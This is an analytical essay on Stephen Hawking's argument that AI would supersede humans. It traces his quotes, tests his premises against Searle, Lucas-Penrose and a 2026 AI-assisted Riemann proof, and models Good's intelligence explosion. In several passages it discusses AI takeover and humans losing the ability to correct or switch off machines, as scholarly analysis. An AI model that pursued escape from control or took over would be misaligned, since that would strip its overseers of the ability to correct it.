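# Stephen Hawking's argument that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, would be superseded by artificial intelligence

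## What Hawking said and the steps of his argument

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist who worked on black holes and wrote the popular book *A Brief History of Time*. In his later years he warned several times that artificial intelligence (AI) might displace the human race. The best-known version comes from an interview that the BBC broadcast on 2 December 2014. He argued that once people build a machine that can do everything a human mind can do, the machine will improve itself faster and faster, while humans change only as fast as biology allows.

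Hawking was asked about AI because of the computer he spoke through. He had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease, and composed his sentences on a screen for a synthesiser to read out. Intel had just built him a new system, with software from SwiftKey, a British company behind a smartphone keyboard app. The software, a basic form of AI, learned from his writing and suggested the word he might want next. The interviewer, Rory Cellan-Jones, explained in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that SwiftKey's involvement was the context for his question. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply to Hawking by the AI researcher Mark Bishop, reports that the question was how far engineers had come towards creating artificial intelligence.

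Hawking said the "primitive forms" of AI already in use had proved very useful. But he warned, as quoted in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." Such a machine would "take off on its own", he said, and redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate". He finished with the sentence that people have repeated ever since: because humans are "limited by slow biological evolution", they "couldn't compete, and would be superseded."

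Hawking used "full artificial intelligence" to mean a machine that matches or surpasses humans across all mental abilities. In the longer quotation published by Rappler, a Philippine news site, his prediction begins "Once humans develop artificial intelligence", so he was describing what would follow if people built such a machine. He gave no date.

### The longer version and its origin in 2001

On the same day, Hawking gave the Financial Times a fuller statement, reported in *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*. He accepted that genetic engineering would let people increase the complexity of their DNA and "improve the human race", but thought they would wait about 18 years to see any benefit. Computers, he said, double their speed and memory every 18 months, citing Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power at a regular interval. He said the risk was that computers would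 "develop intelligence and take over". The sentence about slow biological evolution followed, word for word as on the BBC.

Eighteen years contain twelve periods of 18 months, and twelve doublings multiply a quantity by 4,096. Computers therefore become about four thousand times faster in the time a genetically altered baby needs to reach adulthood. Hawking was comparing computers with genetic engineering, the fast way of changing human biology, but his closing sentence switched to natural evolution, the slow way.

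Much of this dated from 2001, when the German magazine Focus asked Hawking which was more likely to succeed mankind, robots with a superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered super race. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, published the answer as Hawking supplied it. It includes the 18 years, the 18 months and the danger that computers will develop intelligence and take over. A month later, Highfield (2001), in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*, printed practically the same paragraph as Hawking's answer to a question about genetically modified humans. Hawking reused other phrases too. In a June 2014 interview with the comedian John Oliver, he called AI "a real danger in the not-too-distant future" that could "outsmart us all", according to Raw Story's *That time Stephen Hawking hilariously explained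 killer robots to John Oliver* (2018). Both phrases appear again in the Financial Times. Hawking built each sentence word by word on a screen, so he probably reused passages for practical reasons.

News organisations misreported the 2001 answer. The Associated Press' *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) presented genetic engineering as something humans would have to do if they hoped to compete, and quoted Hawking as saying that "we should follow this road" to keep biological systems superior to electronic ones. That sentence does not appear in the text he supplied. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking*, repeated it under a headline about "GM people", and Paton Walsh (2001), in *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, misreported computers as doubling their performance every month. Angelica attributed the errors to a double translation, from English into German and back. IT World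 Canada's *Stephen Hawking* correctly kept the 18-year delay, which shows why he could not have been relying on genetic engineering alone.

In 2001 Hawking urged a direct connection between brain and computer, so that machines would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. He cited the 18 years to show that genetic engineering was too slow for this purpose. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, on whose website Angelica's correction appeared, had called the genetic proposal unrealistic when he read the garbled version. He was pleased to find that Hawking's real view was close to his own.

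The correction affects how one reads the later statement. In 2001, Hawking used the contrast between 18 years and 18 months to argue for a remedy. In the 2014 version, as the Financial Times printed it, he used the same numbers to support a forecast, and the sentence about humans being unable to compete replaced the brain connection. He did recommend colonies on other planets in that interview, but as insurance against disasters on Earth in general.

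### Hawking's other statements, and their standing

Seven months before the BBC interview, Hawking signed *Stephen Hawking*, an article in the Independent, with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The four wrote that no physical law stops anyone from arranging particles so that they compute better than a human brain does. They credited the next step to Irving Good, who had realised in 1965 that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. They thought the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

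In October 2015 Hawking answered questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his replies, which are more careful than his BBC interview. He argued that the danger lay in an AI's competence rather than malice, just as someone building a hydroelectric dam might flood an anthill without hating ants. He singled out the point at which an AI becomes better than humans at designing AI, because it could then improve itself without their help. He also told readers to distrust anyone who was sure that human-level AI would, or would not, arrive in their lifetime, and briefly discussed the drives such a machine might develop.

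*Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death, repeats the sentence about slow biological evolution almost unchanged, according to extracts quoted by KHOU, a Houston television station. De Haldevang's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* also quotes the anthill passage from the book. Hawking evidently still stood by the argument.

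These sources are all interviews, journalism and popular writing, and should not be read as a worked-out theory. In *Rory Cellan-Jones*, a conversation with Sharpe (2021), Cellan-Jones recalled that people who knew more about AI than Hawking, since it "wasn't his particular field", had found the warning slightly hysterical. He had more or less agreed with them, but by 2021 he was less comfortable with that view because Russell, who specialised in AI, was giving a similar warning in the BBC's Reith Lectures.

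The sharpest criticism at the time came from Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and moral philosopher in Paris, who told Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, that Hawking had no data to support the idea of a technology developing separately from humans. That was fair in 2014. Many other critics disputed the timing. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, expected full AI to take many more decades, and SwiftKey's co-founder Ben Medlock advised strong scepticism about claims that it was imminent. Neither remark weakens Hawking's argument, which doesn't depend on when full AI arrives. Nick Bostrom, who directed a programme on future technology at Oxford, saw no immediate threat but expected "significant existential risks" when machine intelligence eventually surpasses biological intelligence.

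Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, compared the pace of machines with that of living things long before Hawking did. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". In it he set the "gigantic strides" of machinery against the "slow progress of the animal and vegetable kingdom" and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He thought machines advanced faster because humans select among them, and human selection acts more promptly than natural selection, though he thought it less sure. Like Hawking, he used the verb "supersede", writing that watches might one day supersede clocks, which would then die out like the prehistoric reptiles. He foresaw a milder fate for humans, who would be to the machine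 what the horse and the dog are to man. They would probably be better off than before, and the machines would treat them kindly because they needed people to feed, repair and reproduce them. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once, so it is hard to tell how much of it Butler meant. He went on to develop the idea in "The Book of the Machines", a group of chapters in his novel *Erewhon*. Butler's machines rely on people for all their improvements, and Hawking's version adds the power of machines to redesign themselves.

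### Natural selection

"Biological evolution" in Hawking's sentence chiefly means evolution by natural selection, the process Darwin described. Living things inherit instructions for building and running their bodies in the form of DNA, a long molecule that cells copy imperfectly whenever they reproduce. In the public lecture *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) explained that many copying mistakes are harmful and die out with their carriers. Others make no difference and drift through the population by chance. A few help their carriers survive and reproduce, so they become more common with each generation. Natural selection is the unplanned change in a population, not in any individual organism, that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others.

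A made-up example shows why this is slow in humans. Suppose that one person in a thousand carries a helpful variant, and that carriers have on average 10 per cent more children than other people, which would be an enormous advantage. Suppose too, for simplicity, that every child of a carrier inherits it. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. The variant reaches half the population after *n* generations, where

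1.1ⁿ = 999, so n = ln 999 / ln 1.1 ≈ 72.

At 28 years to a human generation, that is about two thousand years for one change. Bacteria that divide every hour would get there in three days. The unit of time in natural selection is the generation, and humans have long ones. They also have to wait for a useful copying error to turn up in the first place. (In the same lecture Hawking put the net change in human DNA at roughly one bit of information a year.)

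An engineer works under neither limit. She can change a design on purpose, test it the same afternoon, install the better version in every copy and start again the next day. If she is improving a system that can itself do engineering, each round can also make the next one faster. Hawking's argument rests on this contrast, although he knew it was incomplete. His 1996 lecture also describes how humans pass on knowledge through books and may come to rewrite their own DNA.

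### The five premises

Hawking never numbered his steps. Taken apart, the 2014 statement needs five of them:

1. The capability premise: people can build a full artificial intelligence.
2. The self-redesign premise: such a machine would improve itself at an increasing rate without human help.
3. The slow-evolution premise: humans can improve only at the pace of biological evolution, which is far slower.
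4. The competition premise: AI systems and humans would contend for the same limited things.
5. The displacement premise: the side that improves more slowly loses the competition and gives way to the other.

The conclusion is that if people do build a full artificial intelligence, it will supersede them.

Premises 1 to 3 are about ability, and they support only the conclusion that machines will overtake humans and keep pulling further ahead. The starting point affects the timing less than one might expect. If a machine starts with a thousandth of some human ability, its ability doubles every 18 months, and the human level stays fixed, the machine catches up after about ten doublings, or 15 years. That is less than the 18 years Hawking allowed for one round of genetic engineering. The calculation assumes that ability grows at the same rate as speed and memory. Hawking himself distinguished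 speed from ability in a 1998 White House lecture, when he said, according to The Independent, that computers had "speed but no intelligence".

Moore's law also doesn't support the premise that AI would redesign itself, because human engineers produced those doublings. They show that people can improve machines quickly, as Butler had already observed, but they don't show whether machines would keep improving without people.

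The argument needs premises 4 and 5 to get from humans being overtaken to humans being superseded. Hawking's words "couldn't compete" combine two claims: that humans and AI would be in competition, and that the slower party would lose. Either claim can be false even if everything before it in the argument is true. Chess programs had surpassed the best human players years before 2014, but people kept playing chess because the programs weren't competing for anything the players had. And when two parties do want the same things, the weaker one sometimes survives by finding a niche or something to trade.

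Hawking supports some steps of the argument better than others. For the capability premise, he uses the argument from physics in the joint article. He restated it in *LCFI Launch* (Hawking, 2016), a speech at the opening of a research centre in Cambridge, saying he saw "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve. He relies on Good's reasoning for self-redesign and on the figures about DNA for slow evolution. He offers very little support for displacement. The anthill only illustrates how a stronger party might do harm without meaning to. The nearest thing to a precedent is in the 1996 lecture, where Hawking suggests that machines might one day take over from life built on DNA, "just as DNA may have replaced an earlier form of life". That replacement, if it took place, happened more than three billion years ago, and Hawking admitted that no one knows what the earlier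 forms were.

Hawking also opens with a warning that full artificial intelligence *could* spell the end of the human race, but closes with a flat prediction that humans *would* be superseded. All five premises must hold in full to support the prediction, so someone who thinks each is merely plausible has grounds only for the warning.

### Three meanings of "superseded"

Humans could be superseded, or replaced, in more than one way, and reporters described different ones within days of the interview. The Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014) opened with the possibility that the human race could become extinct, a natural reading of the phrase "the end of the human race". Cellan-Jones, in his follow-up for the BBC, wrote of AI "making us obsolete", in which case humans may still exist for a long time. In the Financial Times version, computers "take over", so humans lose control of events, whatever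 else happens to them.

Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, described a similar range of outcomes when the BBC asked him for a second opinion. He said nobody can know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them without limit, ignore and sideline them, or conceivably destroy them. The last two outcomes correspond to human unimportance and extinction. If the machine helped people without limit, Hawking's conclusion would be false unless the machine was also in charge.

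Hawking did not define "superseded" in any of these statements. He came closest in 1996, in a passage about competition between humans. He expected some people to ignore the laws against human genetic engineering and produce improved humans, and he foresaw political trouble with the unimproved ones, "who won't be able to compete". He wrote that they would presumably "die out, or become unimportant". The 2018 book repeats the passage, still about superhumans rather than AI.

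The 1996 argument is still a reasonable guide to what Hawking meant in 2014, because the two arguments are nearly the same. The superhumans of 1996 are "self-designing beings, who are improving themselves at an ever-increasing rate", and those who cannot redesign themselves fall behind and drop out. Replacing the superhumans with machines gives the argument in his BBC answer. If the parallel holds, Hawking had at least two outcomes in mind and did not choose between them. His "presumably" also suggests that he had not worked out how humans would lose.

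The choice of meaning matters because each one requires different evidence. Someone who argues for extinction has to show that machines would kill people or take away something they cannot live without. Someone who argues for unimportance has to show only that human work and decisions would stop making much difference to what happens, which could be true even if billions of people lived comfortably. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct the machines or switch them off, and it could happen while people are still useful to the machines. Butler's humans are in that position, since they are well fed and necessary to their owners but unable to leave.

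Humans could lose control of AI systems without dying out, although extinction would also mean losing control. Evidence that they might lose control is therefore not by itself evidence that they would die out. Even if every premise is granted, Hawking's argument about rates of improvement shows only that humans would be "superseded". The literal claim of "the end of the human race" requires further argument.

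## Whether a machine could match every human ability

Most of the experts who answered Hawking in December 2014 argued about when full AI might arrive. But Mark Bishop, professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, wrote in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* that computers will never replicate all human mental faculties, because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. If he is right, and if the missing faculties affect what a machine can do, the premise that machines could match every human ability is false, and the rest of Hawking's argument fails too.

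### Understanding and consciousness

Bishop's argument about understanding relies on the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a computer program written out as instructions. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to copy out Chinese symbols in reply. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the program does only what he does, so Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rule cannot produce meaning. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop applied the same reasoning to deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data. His example was a Google network that in 2012 learned to pick out cats from ten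 million unlabelled images.

Bishop's argument about consciousness, which he calls Dancing with Pixies, is his own. It starts from the assumption that running the right program is enough to give a robot a conscious sensation. On any one occasion, with its inputs fixed, the program passes through a series of states. A cup of tea also passes through a series of states as its molecules move about. Someone could write a table pairing the tea's states with the program's, and by that table the tea has run the program too. On the starting assumption, the tea should then have the same sensation, and so should everything else in the universe. Bishop finds this unbelievable and rejects the assumption. Critics such as the philosopher David Chalmers reply that running a program also involves what the system would have done with other inputs, and a cup of tea has no such alternatives built into it.

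Hawking's argument survives even if Bishop is right in both disputes. Searle starts from a program that answers as well as a native speaker, and Bishop's robot behaves the same way whether or not it feels anything. Bishop takes Hawking to need what he calls "strong AI", a machine that really thinks and understands because of the program it runs, rather than "weak AI", which only simulates intelligent behaviour. But every step of Hawking's argument concerns what the machine does, and a good enough simulation does the same things. A simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet, but a factory can make a working chip from a design produced by a machine that understands nothing.

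Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, made a similar distinction. The college's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking* presents him as one of many academics who were less pessimistic than Hawking. In *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan considers a machine that matches a typical person in almost every kind of intellectual work. He thinks it would have to be aware of the world, because it would need language, and people use language mainly to talk about the world. He sees no obvious reason why it would have to be capable of suffering or joy, and finds it easy to imagine such a machine working "coldly and without feeling", though he is less sure what to say about a machine whose every goal people frustrated. Hawking's argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. According to *Conscious artificial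 intelligence and biological naturalism*, nobody can yet say definitively whether they are, since researchers don't agree on what consciousness minimally requires.

Rollo Carpenter also accepted that a machine could match every human ability. He told the BBC that people were a long way from having the computing power or the algorithms for full AI, but he expected it within a few decades. He was less worried than Hawking about the consequences, and thought humans would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time".

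Bishop argues that a robot without understanding, consciousness or insight cannot form goals of its own, so whatever it seems to want reflects what its designer wanted. It would have no reason to subjugate anyone unless an engineer told it to. One of his own examples counts against this. In April 2011 two automatic pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, pushed up the price of Peter Lawrence's out-of-print book *The Making of a Fly* to $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. Neither designer can have wanted that price. Bishop tells the story as a light-hearted warning about "artificial stupidity", but he seriously worries that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict in the same way. He therefore agrees with Hawking that machines may threaten humanity's existence, though he expects them to do so without ever becoming as clever as people.

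### The Lucas-Penrose argument

Bishop's claim about mathematical insight is a different sort of objection, because it concerns an ability that computers supposedly lack. He took it from the Oxford mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who built on an argument that the philosopher John Lucas had published a generation earlier.

It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For any formal system F that is consistent, meaning that it never yields a contradiction, and strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G, in the language of F, that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, F could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G, and F would be inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove G, and G is true because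 that is what it states.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, applied this to computers. A machine follows fixed rules from a fixed starting point, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system. A consistent machine can never produce that system's G, but a human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that even a machine that adds infinitely many such sentences has another that it cannot produce.

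The trouble lies in what the human actually sees, which is only a conditional:

If F is consistent, then G is true.

A machine working in F can prove that conditional too. Proving G also requires knowing that F is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of this within F. If F is supposed to capture a person's reasoning, that person has to know that their reasoning contains no hidden contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared. Lucas answered that people drop their contradictions when they notice them, and later that one may have to assume one's own consistency in order to think at all. Even if people have to make that assumption, it could be false. Another philosopher, Paul Benacerraf, pointed out that people might be machines whose formal system is too complex for any human to construct its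 Gödel sentence.

Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994 with a first-person version. Suppose some system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though by supposition it captures all my reasoning. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

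Chalmers thinks the weakest step is the claim that we know our own reasoning is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that he was concerned only with what they regard as unassailably true. McDermott thought this too vague to help. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, rejects both versions and argues that Gödel's theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable.

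The objections show that Lucas and Penrose lack a proof, but don't establish that human thought is a computation. Even if Penrose were right, that wouldn't rule out every kind of machine. He suggested that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. If a physical process in the brain does what no computer can, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same process, and Hawking's argument from physics would apply to that device.

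### What the Riemann proof changes

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a very tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from the standard estimate. This became known as the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody could prove it for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of their members had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, written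 in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof therefore lies within a fixed formal system, so it cannot refute Lucas, who argued that every consistent machine misses at least one truth, its own Gödel sentence. He never named a famous theorem that machines would fail to prove, and a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still miss its Gödel sentence. In principle, a program that listed all possible proofs in order of length would eventually have found a proof of the hypothesis, though not in any useful time.

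Bishop's practical prediction has fared much worse. He had said that computers would continue to fail because they lacked insight, which mathematicians need since they cannot try everything. A computer has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many regard as the most important conjecture in mathematics. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably their most difficult mental work.

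Someone who sides with Bishop could credit Alpöge with the insight. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. According to Alpöge's account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the proof does not show that Claude could have managed without him. But if a mathematician had made that suggestion, people would call it insight, and it is hard to see why the word should not apply when Claude makes it.

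De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a real proof must give people understanding, and that this one doesn't. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof and put its length at about 60,000 pages. Mathematicians want to learn from proofs, so an unreadable one is a loss to them. It also won't reassure anyone worried by Hawking's warning, because a machine is harder to supervise when people cannot follow its work.

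### Creativity and the remaining gaps

In *Stephen Hawking’s warning on end of the human race is wrong*, Irish Times science editor Dick Ahlstrom based his reply to Hawking on creativity, which he called "the preserve of the human mind". He noted that a chess program cannot do the work of a calculator, and that software for guessing a shopper's tastes cannot play chess. He thought any cleverness in such programs belonged to the people who wrote them. He added that slow evolution had given humans large brains that learn very quickly. He admitted that specialists would find his account of AI oversimplified.

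He was right that the programs of 2014 were narrow, but Claude is a general-purpose model. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay from shortly before the Riemann proof, notes that nobody specifically designed the mathematical abilities of today's models, which emerged as the models became more capable. That makes it harder to credit all of the models' cleverness to their programmers.

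Whether the models are creative depends on the test. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech proposed one that the World Economic Forum (2015) described soon after Hawking's interview. An evaluator asks the machine to make something that meets a set of constraints, chosen so that meeting them would count as evidence of creative thinking in a person. Proving a famous conjecture would surely qualify. Many of the celebrated AI results in mathematics have been counterexamples, which a machine might find by guessing, since a single one is enough. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, quoted in The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, said in August 2026 that models can also find proofs of difficult statements. The Riemann proof, which had to cover every case, supported his claim three months later.

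The essay on the end of mathematics sets a higher bar, which is inventing new theories and structures. According to the essay, AI had not yet met this bar but would, probably "sooner rather than later". Mathematicians are still working out what is in the Riemann proof, so it is too early to tell whether it contains ideas of that kind.

Progress in mathematics has been surprisingly fast. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recalls that by the start of 2026 people had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions listed in 2000. Within the year, mathematicians working with AI announced solutions to two more.

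However, success in mathematics may make AI seem closer to matching every human ability than it is. Bishop borrows from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus the image of a monkey that climbs a tree and gets a little nearer the moon, but can never reach it by climbing. Lean checks each step of a proof immediately, so a system can fail and try again thousands of times without anyone's help. Few other tasks allow this. Tony Cohn, the Leeds professor, told Ingham and Mollard in 2014 that robots did badly in open, messy places full of noise, movement and faces because they lacked common sense. Those robots are long out of date, but a proof in Lean can't show that their successors do better. The Riemann proof also doesn't show that AI can complete a long project unsupervised, since Alpöge directed the work for months.

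Full AI in Hawking's sense therefore goes beyond what the mathematical results establish, but his argument does not require it. A machine that designed better AI than any human engineer but could not find its way around a crowded kitchen would not be a full AI, yet it could still set off the process he feared. In his Reddit answers, Hawking put the turning point at the moment when AI becomes better than humans at designing AI.

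## Whether such a machine would redesign itself ever faster

In his BBC answer, Hawking claimed that the machine would improve itself "on its own" and "at an ever increasing rate". Either claim could be true without the other. Engineers with good AI tools might improve AI faster every year while staying in charge of the work, and a machine left to itself might improve very slowly. The measurements of autumn 2026 give some support to the claim about the rate, but very little to the claim about independence.

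### Good's argument and Hawking's version

Both claims go back to Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument runs as follows:

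1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is far better at it than any person.
3. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine could do the same, and so could each of its successors.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for the process in which an AI improves the design of AI and the improved AI does so again. Good was much more optimistic than Hawking, and wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

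The weak point is the word "unquestionably". Steps 3 and 4 give an endless series of improvements, but their total could be very small. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the second designs one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. No machine would ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's premises allow this, because they don't specify how big each improvement is or how long it takes.

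Hawking made the argument more carefully in 2015, when a Reddit user asked him whether a creature could ever become more intelligent than its creator. As Tegmark records, Hawking answered that humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. Chess programs that beat their own programmers are a better example, because nobody designed Einstein. In the same answers, Hawking said that once AI becomes better than humans at AI design, people "may face" an intelligence explosion, which could end with machines that exceed human intelligence by more than humans exceed that of snails.

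This version requires a machine to excel at only one kind of work, rather than at all of them as Good's does. Hawking also replaced Good's "unquestionably" with "may". A year earlier he had set an even weaker condition, telling the Financial Times that AI could become a real danger if it could design improvements to itself. A machine can do that even if it is a much worse designer than its engineers, and experimental programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine already rewrite parts of their own code. The 2015 condition is better, because a machine that designs worse than people adds little to what they would have achieved anyway.

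### How the returns decide the pace

Measuring Good's loop requires a unit of ability. No scale of intelligence gives "twice as much" a clear meaning, so researchers often use a substitute called effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the increase in effective compute between an older and a newer model as how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model with the older one's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. A model with twice the effective compute isn't necessarily twice as useful.

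Now suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months, and that each later doubling takes a fixed fraction *q* of the time of the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is

12 × (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) months.

If *q* is 0.8, the doublings together never take more than 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, however many there are. If *q* is exactly 1, ability doubles every 12 months, which is exponential growth of the kind Moore's law describes. If *q* is 1.2, ability still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last (12 months, 14.4 months, 17.3 months and so on).

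| Doublings completed | Months, if each takes 80% as long as the last | Months, if each takes equally long | Months, if each takes 120% as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 89 |
| 10 | 54 | 120 | 312 |
| 20 | 59 | 240 | 2,240 |

The fastest and slowest cases are less than five months apart after two doublings, but more than 180 years apart after twenty. It is therefore hard to distinguish the cases using early data, which matters for the measurements of 2026.

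No real process could complete the 80 per cent series. The thirtieth doubling would take about 14 hours, the fiftieth about nine minutes and the hundredth eight milliseconds. Long before that, the machine would have to wait for experiments to finish, for factories to make chips and for power stations to supply electricity. The fraction must rise at some point, so the practical result depends on how many doublings come first. Ten would multiply ability by about a thousand in four and a half years, which would be enough for Hawking's argument.

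His phrase "ever increasing rate" is also ambiguous. If ability doubles every 12 months, each year adds more than the year before, so the rate increases in the everyday sense even though the doubling time stays the same. Good's explosion requires the doubling time to shorten. Hawking's comparison with Moore's law suggests that steady doubling would have been enough for his claim, and his wider argument could hold with slower growth. In the slowing case, ten doublings still take only 26 years, roughly one human generation. If human ability stays the same for that long, a machine that starts near the human level far surpasses it without any explosion.

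Two opposing effects determine *q*. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. But a more capable AI can also do more of the work. Economists describe the first effect with a number *r*, which is how many times ability doubles when the total research ever done doubles. By that definition each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research, and an AI with twice the ability gets through twice as much of it in a month, then

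q = 2^(1/r) / 2.

When *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and *q* is 1. An *r* of about 1.5 gives the 80 per cent series, and an *r* of about 0.8 gives the 120 per cent series. With a human workforce of constant size, the division by 2 no longer applies and *q* is greater than 1, so progress slows unless companies keep hiring. Good's loop differs from this case because the researchers themselves improve.

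Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *r* from historical records of how quickly software became more efficient as research on it grew. They concluded that the feedback could well overcome the diminishing returns, even if nobody built more chips. However, computing power also grew during those years, so some of the gains they attributed to research may have come from better hardware.

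### Computing power, slow experiments and judgement

An AI that thinks of a hundred improvements still has to test which of them work. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) argues that faster researchers can write scripts and fix bugs in hours instead of days, but they still need time on a computing cluster, power and clean data to test an idea. He thinks speeding up the researchers mostly lengthens the queue for hardware.

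How much this matters depends on how far extra researchers can make up for scarce machines. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour includes the work of both people and AI. In this model, ten times the labour on the same machines makes progress about three and a half times as fast.

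If the number of chips stays fixed, an AI with twice the ability speeds up research in Good's loop by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, instead of 2. If each doubling of ability would otherwise have taken 80 per cent as long as the last, it now takes about 109 per cent as long. Progress then gradually slows instead of exploding, even though the AI is doing all the work that people used to do. One reply is that better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, so the effective supply of computing power for research isn't fixed. This would lower the 109 per cent figure, though nobody knows how far.

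Another reply is that companies will buy more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that more revenue pays for more computing power. By his figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 when he wrote. This is also a feedback loop, and it could sustain the acceleration for some time. But it depends on customers, investors and chip factories, so a machine that relied on it would not be accelerating on its own.

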